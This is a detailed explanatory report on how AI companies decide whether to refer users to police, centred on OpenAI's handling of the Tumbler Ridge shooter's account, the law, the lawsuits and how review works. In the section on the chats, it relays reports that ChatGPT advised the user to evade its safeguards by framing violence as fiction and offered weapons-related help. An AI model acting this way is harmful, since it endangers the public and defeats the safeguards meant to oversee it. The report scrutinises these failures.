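# How AI companies decide whether to report users, and how those decisions are checked

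## What an escalation decision is

AI companies use software to scan users' chatbot conversations for signs of violence, child sexual abuse and other serious harm. When the software flags a conversation, the company decides whether to close the case, ban the user, or tell someone outside the company, such as the police. An escalation decision is that choice, together with the steps that take a case from the software to an employee with the authority to settle it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both make such decisions. The practice drew wide attention in February 2026, after news that OpenAI had, eight months earlier and without alerting the police, banned the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

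A Florida arrest later that year followed the full sequence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a local news outlet's account that Anthropic's monitoring software flagged a woman's messages to Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Her intent is still an open question, since the charge doesn't prove it and the public account comes largely from the police.

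### The terms

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff and systems that enforce a company's rules on how people use its product. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) points out that the field has no agreed boundary. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) includes fraud specialists, engineers who automate policies, and people who process police requests.

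A flag is a mark that software or a person puts on a conversation or account for possible harm or rule-breaking. The frontline reviewer is the employee or contractor who first reads the flagged case. Escalation means passing the case to someone with more expertise or authority, usually a colleague. A referral means the company sends information about a user to the police or another authority without being asked. The referral threshold is the written test a case must meet before the company makes a referral.

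*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of how it makes these decisions. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess each flagged conversation alongside the surrounding exchanges and any pattern over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. The staff dismiss the case, act against the account or send the case on for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited subset. OpenAI's threshold for going to the police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

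### What can happen to a flagged case

| Outcome | What the company does | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Closes the case as harmless or low-risk | Nobody |
| Warning | Tells the user to stop | The user |
| Suspension | Blocks the account for a time | The user |
| Ban | Closes the account and may look for the user's other accounts | The user |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Alerts a person already linked to the account | That person |
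| CyberTipline report | Reports suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse | NCMEC, then police |
| Referral to police | Sends information about a threat | Police |
| Sharing with another company | Passes on account details so that another service can look for the same person | The other company |

A company can combine several of these, such as by banning a user and calling the police on the same day. A case is closed without referral if the company reviews it and doesn't report it to anyone outside, whether or not the user loses the account. This is the usual result. According to OpenAI, most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user, and users can appeal them.

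A newer option is to notify a parent or other contact, which OpenAI does mainly for users in distress. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them when its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The company says it shares only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 it also announced a feature that lets an adult name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

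### Must, may and compelled

US law puts a company in one of three positions, depending on the harm and on who starts the exchange.

*Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires an online provider to report apparent child sexual exploitation offences to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible once it has actual knowledge of them. The offences cover abuse imagery, the sex trafficking of minors and the enticement of minors. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) added trafficking and enticement in May 2024. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. A large provider can now be fined up to $1 million for a repeat failure.

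The duty applies only once a provider knows of such material, and no provider has to monitor its users or search for it. When the facts suggest only that an imagery offence "may be planned or imminent", the provider may report it but does not have to. The provider also has "sole discretion" over how much detail about the user and the communication to include in the report. The most recent amendment, which the U.S. Code's notes date to December 2025, concerned what NCMEC has to pass to the police and did not change the company's duty.

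The company may report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars online services from knowingly divulging the contents of their customers' communications, but section 2702, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, lists exceptions, including one for emergencies. A provider may give contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that somebody is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. A parallel exception covers account records.

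The emergency exception for contents reads the same in the U.S. Code (2010), and the Code's amendment notes show no change to section 2702 since March 2018. An earlier version, which Congress replaced in 2002, used the phrase "immediate danger". The present text omits "immediate" but requires a need to disclose without delay. OpenAI's threshold of imminent and credible risk to others is therefore a company standard, and it is stricter than the law in at least one respect, because the statute covers danger to "any person", including the user. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, although the law would have allowed such referrals in an emergency.

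Section 2702 does not require companies to report users, and US law has mostly left reporting threats of violence optional. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, found no US law that requires providers to disclose credible, serious threats to the police, and contrasts this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes a duty to notify. State chatbot laws mostly address other matters. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, identify four common themes: disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols, and a ban on posing as a licensed professional.

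In the remaining situation, the police serve the company with legal process, such as a search warrant, and the company must respond. It has to judge only whether the demand is valid, not whether the user is dangerous. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, describes a Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI and an FBI warrant to xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its chatbot Grok. OpenAI's policy is to hand over conversation content only for "a valid warrant or equivalent", while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

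An emergency request falls between these positions. The police ask for data without a court order because someone may be in danger. The request comes from outside the company, as a warrant does, but the company may refuse it because its answer falls under the emergency exception.

All of this assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, although Congress could not have had them in mind when it passed the act in 1986. Courts have for two decades treated exchanges between a person and a website's server as electronic communications, and they have counted what people type into a search engine as the contents of communications. Chatbot prompts and replies look much the same. The Homeland Security affidavit also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template. Her argument seems strong to us as a reading of the statute,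 but courts had barely begun to test it. Whether the Fourth Amendment separately protects chatbot conversations was also an open question in 2026, according to *Old Doctrines New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie.

The act also lets a provider give account records to a non-governmental party, such as another AI company, but prohibits it from sharing the conversation itself unless an exception applies.

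### From social media to chatbots

Social media companies developed most of this practice. As online communities grew, these companies had to decide what behaviour to allow, and they formed teams to write rules, handle user complaints and respond to the police. The profession's curriculum, TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals*, now covers incoming legal process and emergency requests, as well as the referrals that a company "may choose to make".

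Detecting child abuse imagery became the most automated part of the work. Many services compare uploaded files with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of previously identified images. This led to nearly 36 million CyberTipline reports in 2023, 85% of them from Meta, according to Pfefferkorn's *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*. A threat written in a user's own words has no hash to match, so software has to estimate its meaning.

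AI companies inherited these methods, but a chatbot conversation differs from a post in ways that affect almost every later stage. A public post has readers, and even a private message has a recipient, who can report it if it frightens them. A chatbot conversation normally has only one human participant, so if the company's software misses the danger, no other user will report it. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* (named for the US crisis line and emergency number) makes the related point that AI systems may encounter signs of violent planning before anyone has made a public threat, and even before the conduct is clearly illegal.

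People also confide in chatbots at length, sharing fears, fiction, anger and half-formed plans, and the company ends up holding what Pfefferkorn calls a comprehensive log of someone's life. This gives a reviewer more to go on than a single post would, but it also makes the review more intrusive and fills the review queue with dark material that was never meant for an audience. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, when no single message would look alarming.

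A chatbot also responds to the user, so it can refuse, calm the user down or point to a crisis line before any reviewer opens the case. A platform hosting a post cannot do this in the same way. But a chatbot's responses can also make matters worse. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 21 US prosecutors wrote to AI companies in December 2026 that chatbots tend to mirror users and "can validate users' harmful impulses". OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. A company that reviews a flagged chat is therefore also reviewing its own product's responses, and a referral may give the police a record of those responses as well as the user's messages.

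### False alarms and misses

A company can make two kinds of mistake in this decision. A false alarm is a case the company treats as dangerous when the case is not. A miss is a dangerous case that nobody flagged, or that the company closed without referral.

The user suffers most of the harm from a false alarm. Pfefferkorn analyses the case of Lawshe, a Verizon customer who had stored adult pornography in the company's cloud service. Verizon's vendor reported two of his images to the CyberTipline after hash matches, although NCMEC's list had tagged one of them only as "unconfirmed". Police arrested Lawshe because of the second report, and he later got the charges dropped. He sued, alleging that both images plainly showed adults and that the vendor had falsely claimed to have viewed the second. A federal court let part of the suit go ahead in February 2025. The parties then settled, and the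 court vacated its order in February 2026, so no court established who was at fault.

A false alarm about a threat of violence can send armed officers to the door of someone who was writing fiction or venting. Van Dort notes that a startled person may react in ways that lead to serious harm. False alarms also take investigators' time away from real cases.

When a company fails to report a user who goes on to hurt people, the harm falls on the victims and their families. The company is affected later, if at all, through lawsuits and bad publicity.

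The legal incentives differ for child abuse material and violence. A provider that knowingly fails to report child abuse material risks large fines, while one that reports too much has broad immunity, and Pfefferkorn argues that this encourages over-reporting. Her example is Amazon, which filed hundreds of thousands of reports in the first half of 2025 after vetting its AI training data. A spokesperson later admitted that they included "a high percentage of false positives". There is no comparable fine for failing to report violence, and a user can sue a provider for disclosure outside the exceptions, although good faith is a defence. From the statutes alone, we would expect too many reports of child abuse material and too few of violence, but public pressure after a shooting could easily outweigh these incentives.

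It is often hard to tell afterwards which error, if any, a company made. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic notified San Francisco police in August 2026 about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged. The report may have been a false alarm, or the threat may have receded once the police knew of it. Missed threats are even harder to count, because a case closed without referral usually becomes known only if violence follows.

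### The stages in order

1. Software or a person flags a conversation or an account.
2. A frontline reviewer reads the case in context, then dismisses it, acts against the account or escalates it.
3. Staff with more expertise investigate the escalated case.
4. They compare it with the referral threshold.
5. Someone with the authority to do so makes the final decision.
6. If the decision is to refer, the company hands information to the police or another recipient.
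7. The company records what it decided and why, and may publish totals.
8. People outside the company check the decision, where they have the means to.

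## The Tumbler Ridge account, from flag to lawsuits

More is public about how OpenAI handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account than about any other AI company decision about whether to report a user. OpenAI has confirmed in writing that its software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. Who decided not to tell the police, and against whose advice, is disputed, and nearly all the evidence on this comes from unnamed sources and plaintiffs.

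### The review in June 2025

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI found a violation and banned the account. It did not refer the case because, she wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

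The public knows about the internal debate from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 20 February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some read them as warnings of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity had not met the bar of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

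Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine that later published details of the chats, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed this sequence of events. That seems to overstate how much of the Journal's version OpenAI confirmed. O'Leary confirmed the flag, the review, the ban and the absence of a referral, but did not mention a disagreement between staff and management. Even Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents many of the victims, described the newspaper's reporting as "confirmed in part" in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026).

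The spokeswoman referred to a risk of harm, while O'Leary wrote about planning, which is narrower because a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan. The letter may be loosely worded. But if the reviewers were looking for a plan, they could have closed a case that worried them. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible on this point.

The other difference concerns the flag. One of the April lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the systems involved more generally, as ones that identify misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". If the plaintiffs have the label right, it would be in tension with the company's finding of no credible and imminent planning, but it would not refute that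 finding, because software may apply a broad category to thousands of chats that turn out to be harmless.

### The second account and the attack

After the ban, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack, opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including bans for violence, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

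Edelson PC (2026), summarising the complaints it filed for the plaintiffs in April, alleges that the shooter continued the same conversations on the second account and that the company "again did nothing". OpenAI says it did not know the account existed. Both statements could be true. The company has not explained whether its software flagged any messages on that account or, if it did, whether it failed to connect them with the banned user.

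When a company bans someone and tells nobody, it remains the only party outside the user's own circle that knows of the danger, and the ban protects people only while the company can recognise the user's next account. In this case, the June reviewers' judgment and the system for catching returning users failed independently. A better threshold would not have improved the detection of second accounts, although an early referral would have made that detection less important.

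The gaming company Roblox may also have had warning signs. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar allegedly used its platform to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of fewer than 2,500 people. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

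### How the decision became public

OpenAI representatives met British Columbia officials the next day. The officials say the company did not mention the flagged account at that meeting and did not ask to be put in touch with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until 12 February, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*, a news aggregator's digest. OpenAI says it approached the police on its own initiative. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news item on a Maryland government website, quotes an RCMP spokesman confirming that the company "reached out to the RCMP after the incident".

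These accounts are consistent. The company went to the police about a week before the Journal's story, but after a meeting with the provincial government at which it did not mention the banned account. It is not publicly known whether the company's representatives at that meeting knew about the account, so it is unclear whether they chose not to disclose it.

OpenAI confirmed the ban to reporters within hours of the Journal's report, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) shows. The next day it said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities. Solomon then called the company's leaders to Ottawa to explain their safety protocols, according to Particle.news' *Canada Summons OpenAI Safety Team Over Flagged Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

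Four ministers attended the meeting on 24 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, reports that OpenAI sent its head of policy, Chan Park, and six others. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so very quickly.

O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In it, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, point distressed users to local help, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. O'Leary also wrote that, under its revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

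That concession is hard to weigh. OpenAI made it sixteen days after the attack, under pressure from ministers, and nobody outside the company can check it without both the chats and the detailed criteria. It does suggest that the case was never an obvious one to dismiss. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the revision seems to predate the attack. But the June case stayed closed, and she did not mention any review of cases decided under the old criteria.

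Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April in a letter published by the local newspaper Tumbler RidgeLines. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, and he repeated a commitment to the mayor and to David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, to look for ways to prevent another such attack. Eby had already disclosed that Altman had agreed to apologise, according to The Next Web (2026). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine and declined to comment further.

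Altman regretted that nobody called the police, but his apology did not contradict O'Leary's position that the case did not meet the threshold then in force. The Next Web argued that the detection had worked and that the apology was for what came after. Detection did work on the shooter's first account, but it failed on the second.

### The lawsuits

The first claim was filed in British Columbia in March 2026. On 29 April, Edelson PC filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco, for people injured in the attack and for families of the dead. The suits allege that OpenAI failed to report the user and, according to Michigan Public (2026), that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help. The difference matters when using the cases as evidence about escalation, because a jury could find the chatbot dangerous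 without faulting the June review, or fault the review without finding the chatbot dangerous.

On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more suits. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that week that the company had approached the litigation with respect for the victims and would continue to engage in good faith.

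So far, OpenAI has argued in court about where the trials should be held. It filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's position that the shooting raises questions about the province's own policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI may also use these points to defend itself on the merits, by arguing that other institutions had their own chances to intervene.

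On 21 September, three days after news of those motions, the province sued OpenAI in the same California court. The province's choice of court weakens the argument that its interests require a trial in British Columbia, though a judge also has to consider where the evidence is. The local school board joined the suit. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a close reading of the 39-page complaint, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Sharma researched the piece with help from Claude, a competitor's product. The province wants to recover the cost of policing, health care, trauma counselling, replacement staff, and demolishing and replacing the school, but it names no sum. It also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and alleges that Altman promised reforms and never followed through. An OpenAI spokesman said the company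 remains committed to working with governments and police.

Sharma found that the province's eight legal claims repeat the first eight in the April complaint by the educational assistant's family, word for word and in the same order. The claims centre on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. As of late September, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the cases, and no court had tested the allegations.

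### The dispute over who decided

The accounts of the June 2025 decision agree that people reviewed the case and that OpenAI did not call the police. They differ on almost everything that happened in between.

| Account | What the reviewers thought | Who decided against a referral |
|---|---|---|
| The Journal's report, via The Decoder | Some saw possible real violence and wanted to contact police | Management |
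| April complaints, via Edelson PC | A credible and specific threat to real people | Leadership |
| September complaints, via NPR | A credible threat to real people | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman ratifying |
| Province's complaint, via Bot Mutiny | Safety staff recommended contacting police | Altman and other leaders |
| OpenAI's letter, by O’Leary | No credible and imminent planning | No person named |
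| Kwon's statement, via NPR | Not addressed | Not Lehane; nobody else named |

Chris Lehane, who is not a defendant, is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. According to Bond (2026), in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the RCMP about the account and that Lehane's team overruled it. Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, alleges in her complaint that the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it.

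Rushlow's complaint makes that claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but cannot vouch for firsthand. The plaintiffs may have a source inside the company, or they may be reasoning from what they think its reporting lines are. Their account of motive is even more speculative. The suits, as quoted in Claims Journal, allege that OpenAI treated the risk of deaths, if it considered them at all, as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand", but nothing public shows what anyone in the discussion thought about the brand.

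Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to him. They report to Kwon, as does the legal department. Kwon also said it was completely untrue that political or public relations factors were at play. He should know, but he is also defending a decision by his own departments. In the passages that Bond quotes, he did not say who made the decision, whether the investigators recommended a referral, or whether Altman approved the outcome. Even if Kwon is right about Lehane, the plaintiffs could still be right that someone senior overruled the investigators.

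The number of lawsuits adds little to the evidence. The province bases its claim that leaders overruled the safety team on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its complaint repeats the newspaper's evidence. Retellings of the Journal's story also disagree about who made the decision. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's version, the dozen employees themselves decided against alerting the authorities.

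Some staff probably pressed for a referral. The Journal's account is detailed, OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered going to the police, and Kwon's published remarks do not address the point. The claim that the global affairs team vetoed a referral has much weaker support, since it rests on a second-hand allegation that the company flatly denies.

### The chats and the missing record

The conversations may soon settle part of this. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them under seal and set 8 December for their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. At the plaintiffs' request, Corley held back conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons. She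 declined to redact possible sexual content, because the chatbot's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" are central to the cases.

OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP investigation as grounds for sealing. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. As reported, that finding concerns OpenAI's showing in a sealing dispute, so it counts against Pfefferkorn's reading of the act but does not refute it.

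Until the release, the public has to rely on two articles in Mother Jones. The first, in September, reported that ChatGPT had discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Later that week, the reporter was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The second article, in November, cited several unnamed sources and reported that the chatbot had called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised on improving it. Corley's remark that many of the communications were already public through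 media coverage suggests that the published excerpts are at least partly genuine.

How much the messages matter to the June decision depends on which account they came from. Messages on the second account would be evidence about the chatbot's behaviour and OpenAI's failure to spot a returning user, but the June reviewers could not have seen them. If the classroom material was on the first account, the decision becomes much harder to defend. The reported advice about fiction could make the decision easier to defend, since a reviewer who opened a chat framed as a story would have had an innocent explanation for it.

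OpenAI's internal records, unlike the logs, would show how much of the conversation the reviewers read, whether they knew the user's age or location, and what they advised. No written record of the decision has become public, but a discussion among a dozen people over whether to call the police probably left messages or case notes. If those include an investigator's recommendation and someone else's refusal, they would settle most of the argument about Lehane. The plaintiffs can demand these records if their cases survive OpenAI's motions.

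## How conversations are flagged, reviewed and passed upward

OpenAI's internal records of the June 2025 decision are not public, but the company has described in general terms how a case moves from software to an investigator. Its competitors have described less. Most of the evidence about what reviewers' work is like comes from contractors who moderated social media or who now rate chatbot conversations, and few of them had to decide whether to call the police.

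### Detection

OpenAI names four kinds of detection software: hash matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models. Social media companies already used hash matching to find known abuse images. Blocklists contain forbidden terms or web addresses. Classifiers are models that estimate how likely a text or image is to belong to a category, such as threats of violence. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, so they can compare a conversation with a written policy and take into account what the user probably meant.

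Hash matching and blocklists find only material that somebody has already catalogued. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), outside organisations maintain the catalogues. OpenAI (2025) named blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier from the US nonprofit Thorn. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends perceptual hashing, which gives each image a digital fingerprint that still matches after small changes such as resizing.

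Classifiers have to find everything else. OpenAI announced a new image classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It scores each unfamiliar image to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive.

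Those two figures describe the same result. If the number of real cases stays the same and the number of flagged images falls by 48%, the share of flagged images that are real cases rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. That could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. In the first case, nine out of ten flagged images a reviewer sees would still be harmless.

Text about violence is harder to classify than images, because the same words can come from very different people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts that are innocent or abusive depending on their context. Its examples, which are typical of hacking and propaganda cases, are translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. Violence has a similar gray zone, since a question about how a past attacker obtained his weapons may come from a student, a novelist or an imitator.

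OpenAI also accepts reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*, last updated in July 2026. These reports are more useful for shared material than for private chats. In its reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI says it runs a specially trained version of its publicly available Moderation API, a classifier, on shared conversations and GPTs. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can publish.

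Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. The company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that several of them can run during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. Depending on the results, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's next response, stop the response, warn the user or close the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) while limiting computing costs and interference with harmless chats, so how thoroughly they scan depends partly on budget.

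Neither company's description gives the score at which a conversation is sent to a human reviewer, or an estimate of how many dangerous conversations score below that cut-off. Those numbers would be more informative than the list of tools, because a company with excellent classifiers and a high cut-off can miss more dangerous conversations than one with mediocre classifiers and a low cut-off. The second will need many more reviewers, though.

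### Human review at OpenAI

The reviewer of a flagged conversation has to decide whether the user broke the rules and whether the user may hurt somebody. OpenAI treats both questions as part of the same review. The answers can differ, since a user can break the rules with a violent fantasy and pose no danger, while someone planning an attack can ask only permitted questions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found a violation but no imminent and credible risk.

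OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality requirements. These limits protect users, most of whom have done nothing dangerous, but they can make it harder for reviewers to follow the instruction to consider the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. OpenAI does not explain how much of a user's history a frontline reviewer can open.

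Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI has not included the criteria in its public account, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company devised its own or used something like the checklists professional threat assessors use.

In a simpler 2025 description, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote of "specialized pipelines" leading to "a small team" that could ban accounts. The 2026 version has a separate investigation stage. OpenAI may have added that stage or only described an existing one more fully.

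At least two OpenAI teams handle serious cases. *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst*, an OpenAI job advertisement, describes a team that covers urgent safety escalations around the clock. Its analysts triage cases, manage incidents that require difficult interpretations of policy or law, and review the quality of other teams' work. OpenAI describes its intelligence and investigations team as a mix of analysts, investigators and security engineers who track malicious uses of its models. According to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, this team recommended contacting the Canadian police. How cases pass between the two teams is not public.

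Park (박, 2026) reports in the South Korean outlet iNews24 that OpenAI told the FBI about a user in a 2026 Florida case after its system detected his messages and staff reviewed them. The 25-year-old man had repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she went, described waiting for her in a gym car park, and claimed to have bought several guns. He later pleaded guilty, though his lawyer said he had never owned a gun.

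That user gave a target, a method and a date. Almost any review process would escalate a case like that, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles ambiguous ones.

### What other companies disclose

| Company | How it flags | Who reviews | What happens to serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers, reasoning models, hashes, blocklists, user reports | "Trained personnel" | Deeper investigation, then possible referral |
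| Anthropic | Claude-based classifiers, hashes, summaries of many chats | Human reviewers, roles not given | Investigation of patterns; no referral process given |
| Google, Gemini API | Automated scans; repeated suspicious activity by a project | Authorised Google employees | Limits, suspension or closure; no referral process given |
| Google, consumer products | Automated systems | Human reviewers, roles not given | Restrictions on the product or Google account; no referral process given |

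The table covers the companies' general descriptions of enforcement. Anthropic's description, *Building safeguards for Claude*, dates from August 2025, a year before the company notified San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive. Anthropic clearly has some process for referrals, since it has made them, but *Building safeguards for Claude* does not describe it.

Google gives the most precise account of a single reviewer's task. Its *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use Gemini through its programming interface, says that authorised employees may look at flagged content and "either confirm or correct the classification" under set guidelines. The reviewer is therefore checking the software's label. OpenAI asks its reviewers to consider whether a person may commit violence, which requires more context and judgment.

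Google keeps the developers' prompts and Gemini's responses for 55 days for this purpose, so a reviewer who opens a case after that can't use those logs to see how it began. For consumer products, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions automated systems, human review, notices to users and appeals, but no levels of escalation.

Most public information about people reading Meta's and Microsoft's chatbot conversations concerns contractors who improve the products. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the company uses customer data to enforce its code of conduct as well as to improve products. The statement includes no details about enforcement.

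### What social media moderators describe

Social media companies have employed people to make similar judgments for much longer, and some have described the work in interviews. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), published by The Verge, Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former moderators who reviewed Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, for the outsourcing firm Cognizant. One of them spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. They earned about $28,800 a year and had nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from what they saw. All had signed agreements not to discuss their work.

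Facebook's accuracy target for the site was 95%, which the site usually missed. To measure accuracy, auditors re-read a small sample of each moderator's decisions and counted a decision as correct if they agreed with it. Moderators could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. This kind of scoring rewards moderators for predicting how a colleague will read the rules. Nobody checks what the user did next, so moderators cannot get credit for correctly suspecting that a user is dangerous.

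Billy Perrigo's 2022 Time article, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, found similar pressure in Nairobi, based on internal documents and interviews with employees. Moderators at the outsourcing firm Sama had a target of about 50 seconds per item, and some took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, then sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in a Kenyan court, alleging exploitation and union-busting.

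In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people, and Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. In Germany, Cengiz Haksöz, who moderated for the contractor Telus International, told a parliamentary committee in 2023 about the psychological strain of the work and the lack of adequate support.

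Researchers have found similar workplaces elsewhere. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), Sarah Roberts interviewed moderators in places including Silicon Valley and the Philippines, and described an industry that hid the work through outsourcing and secrecy agreements. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University reported that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook, most of them employed by outside firms. Facebook said that three million items were flagged a day, and its chief executive admitted that moderators got more than one in ten wrong. From those figures, Barrett calculated that they made about 300,000 mistakes a day.

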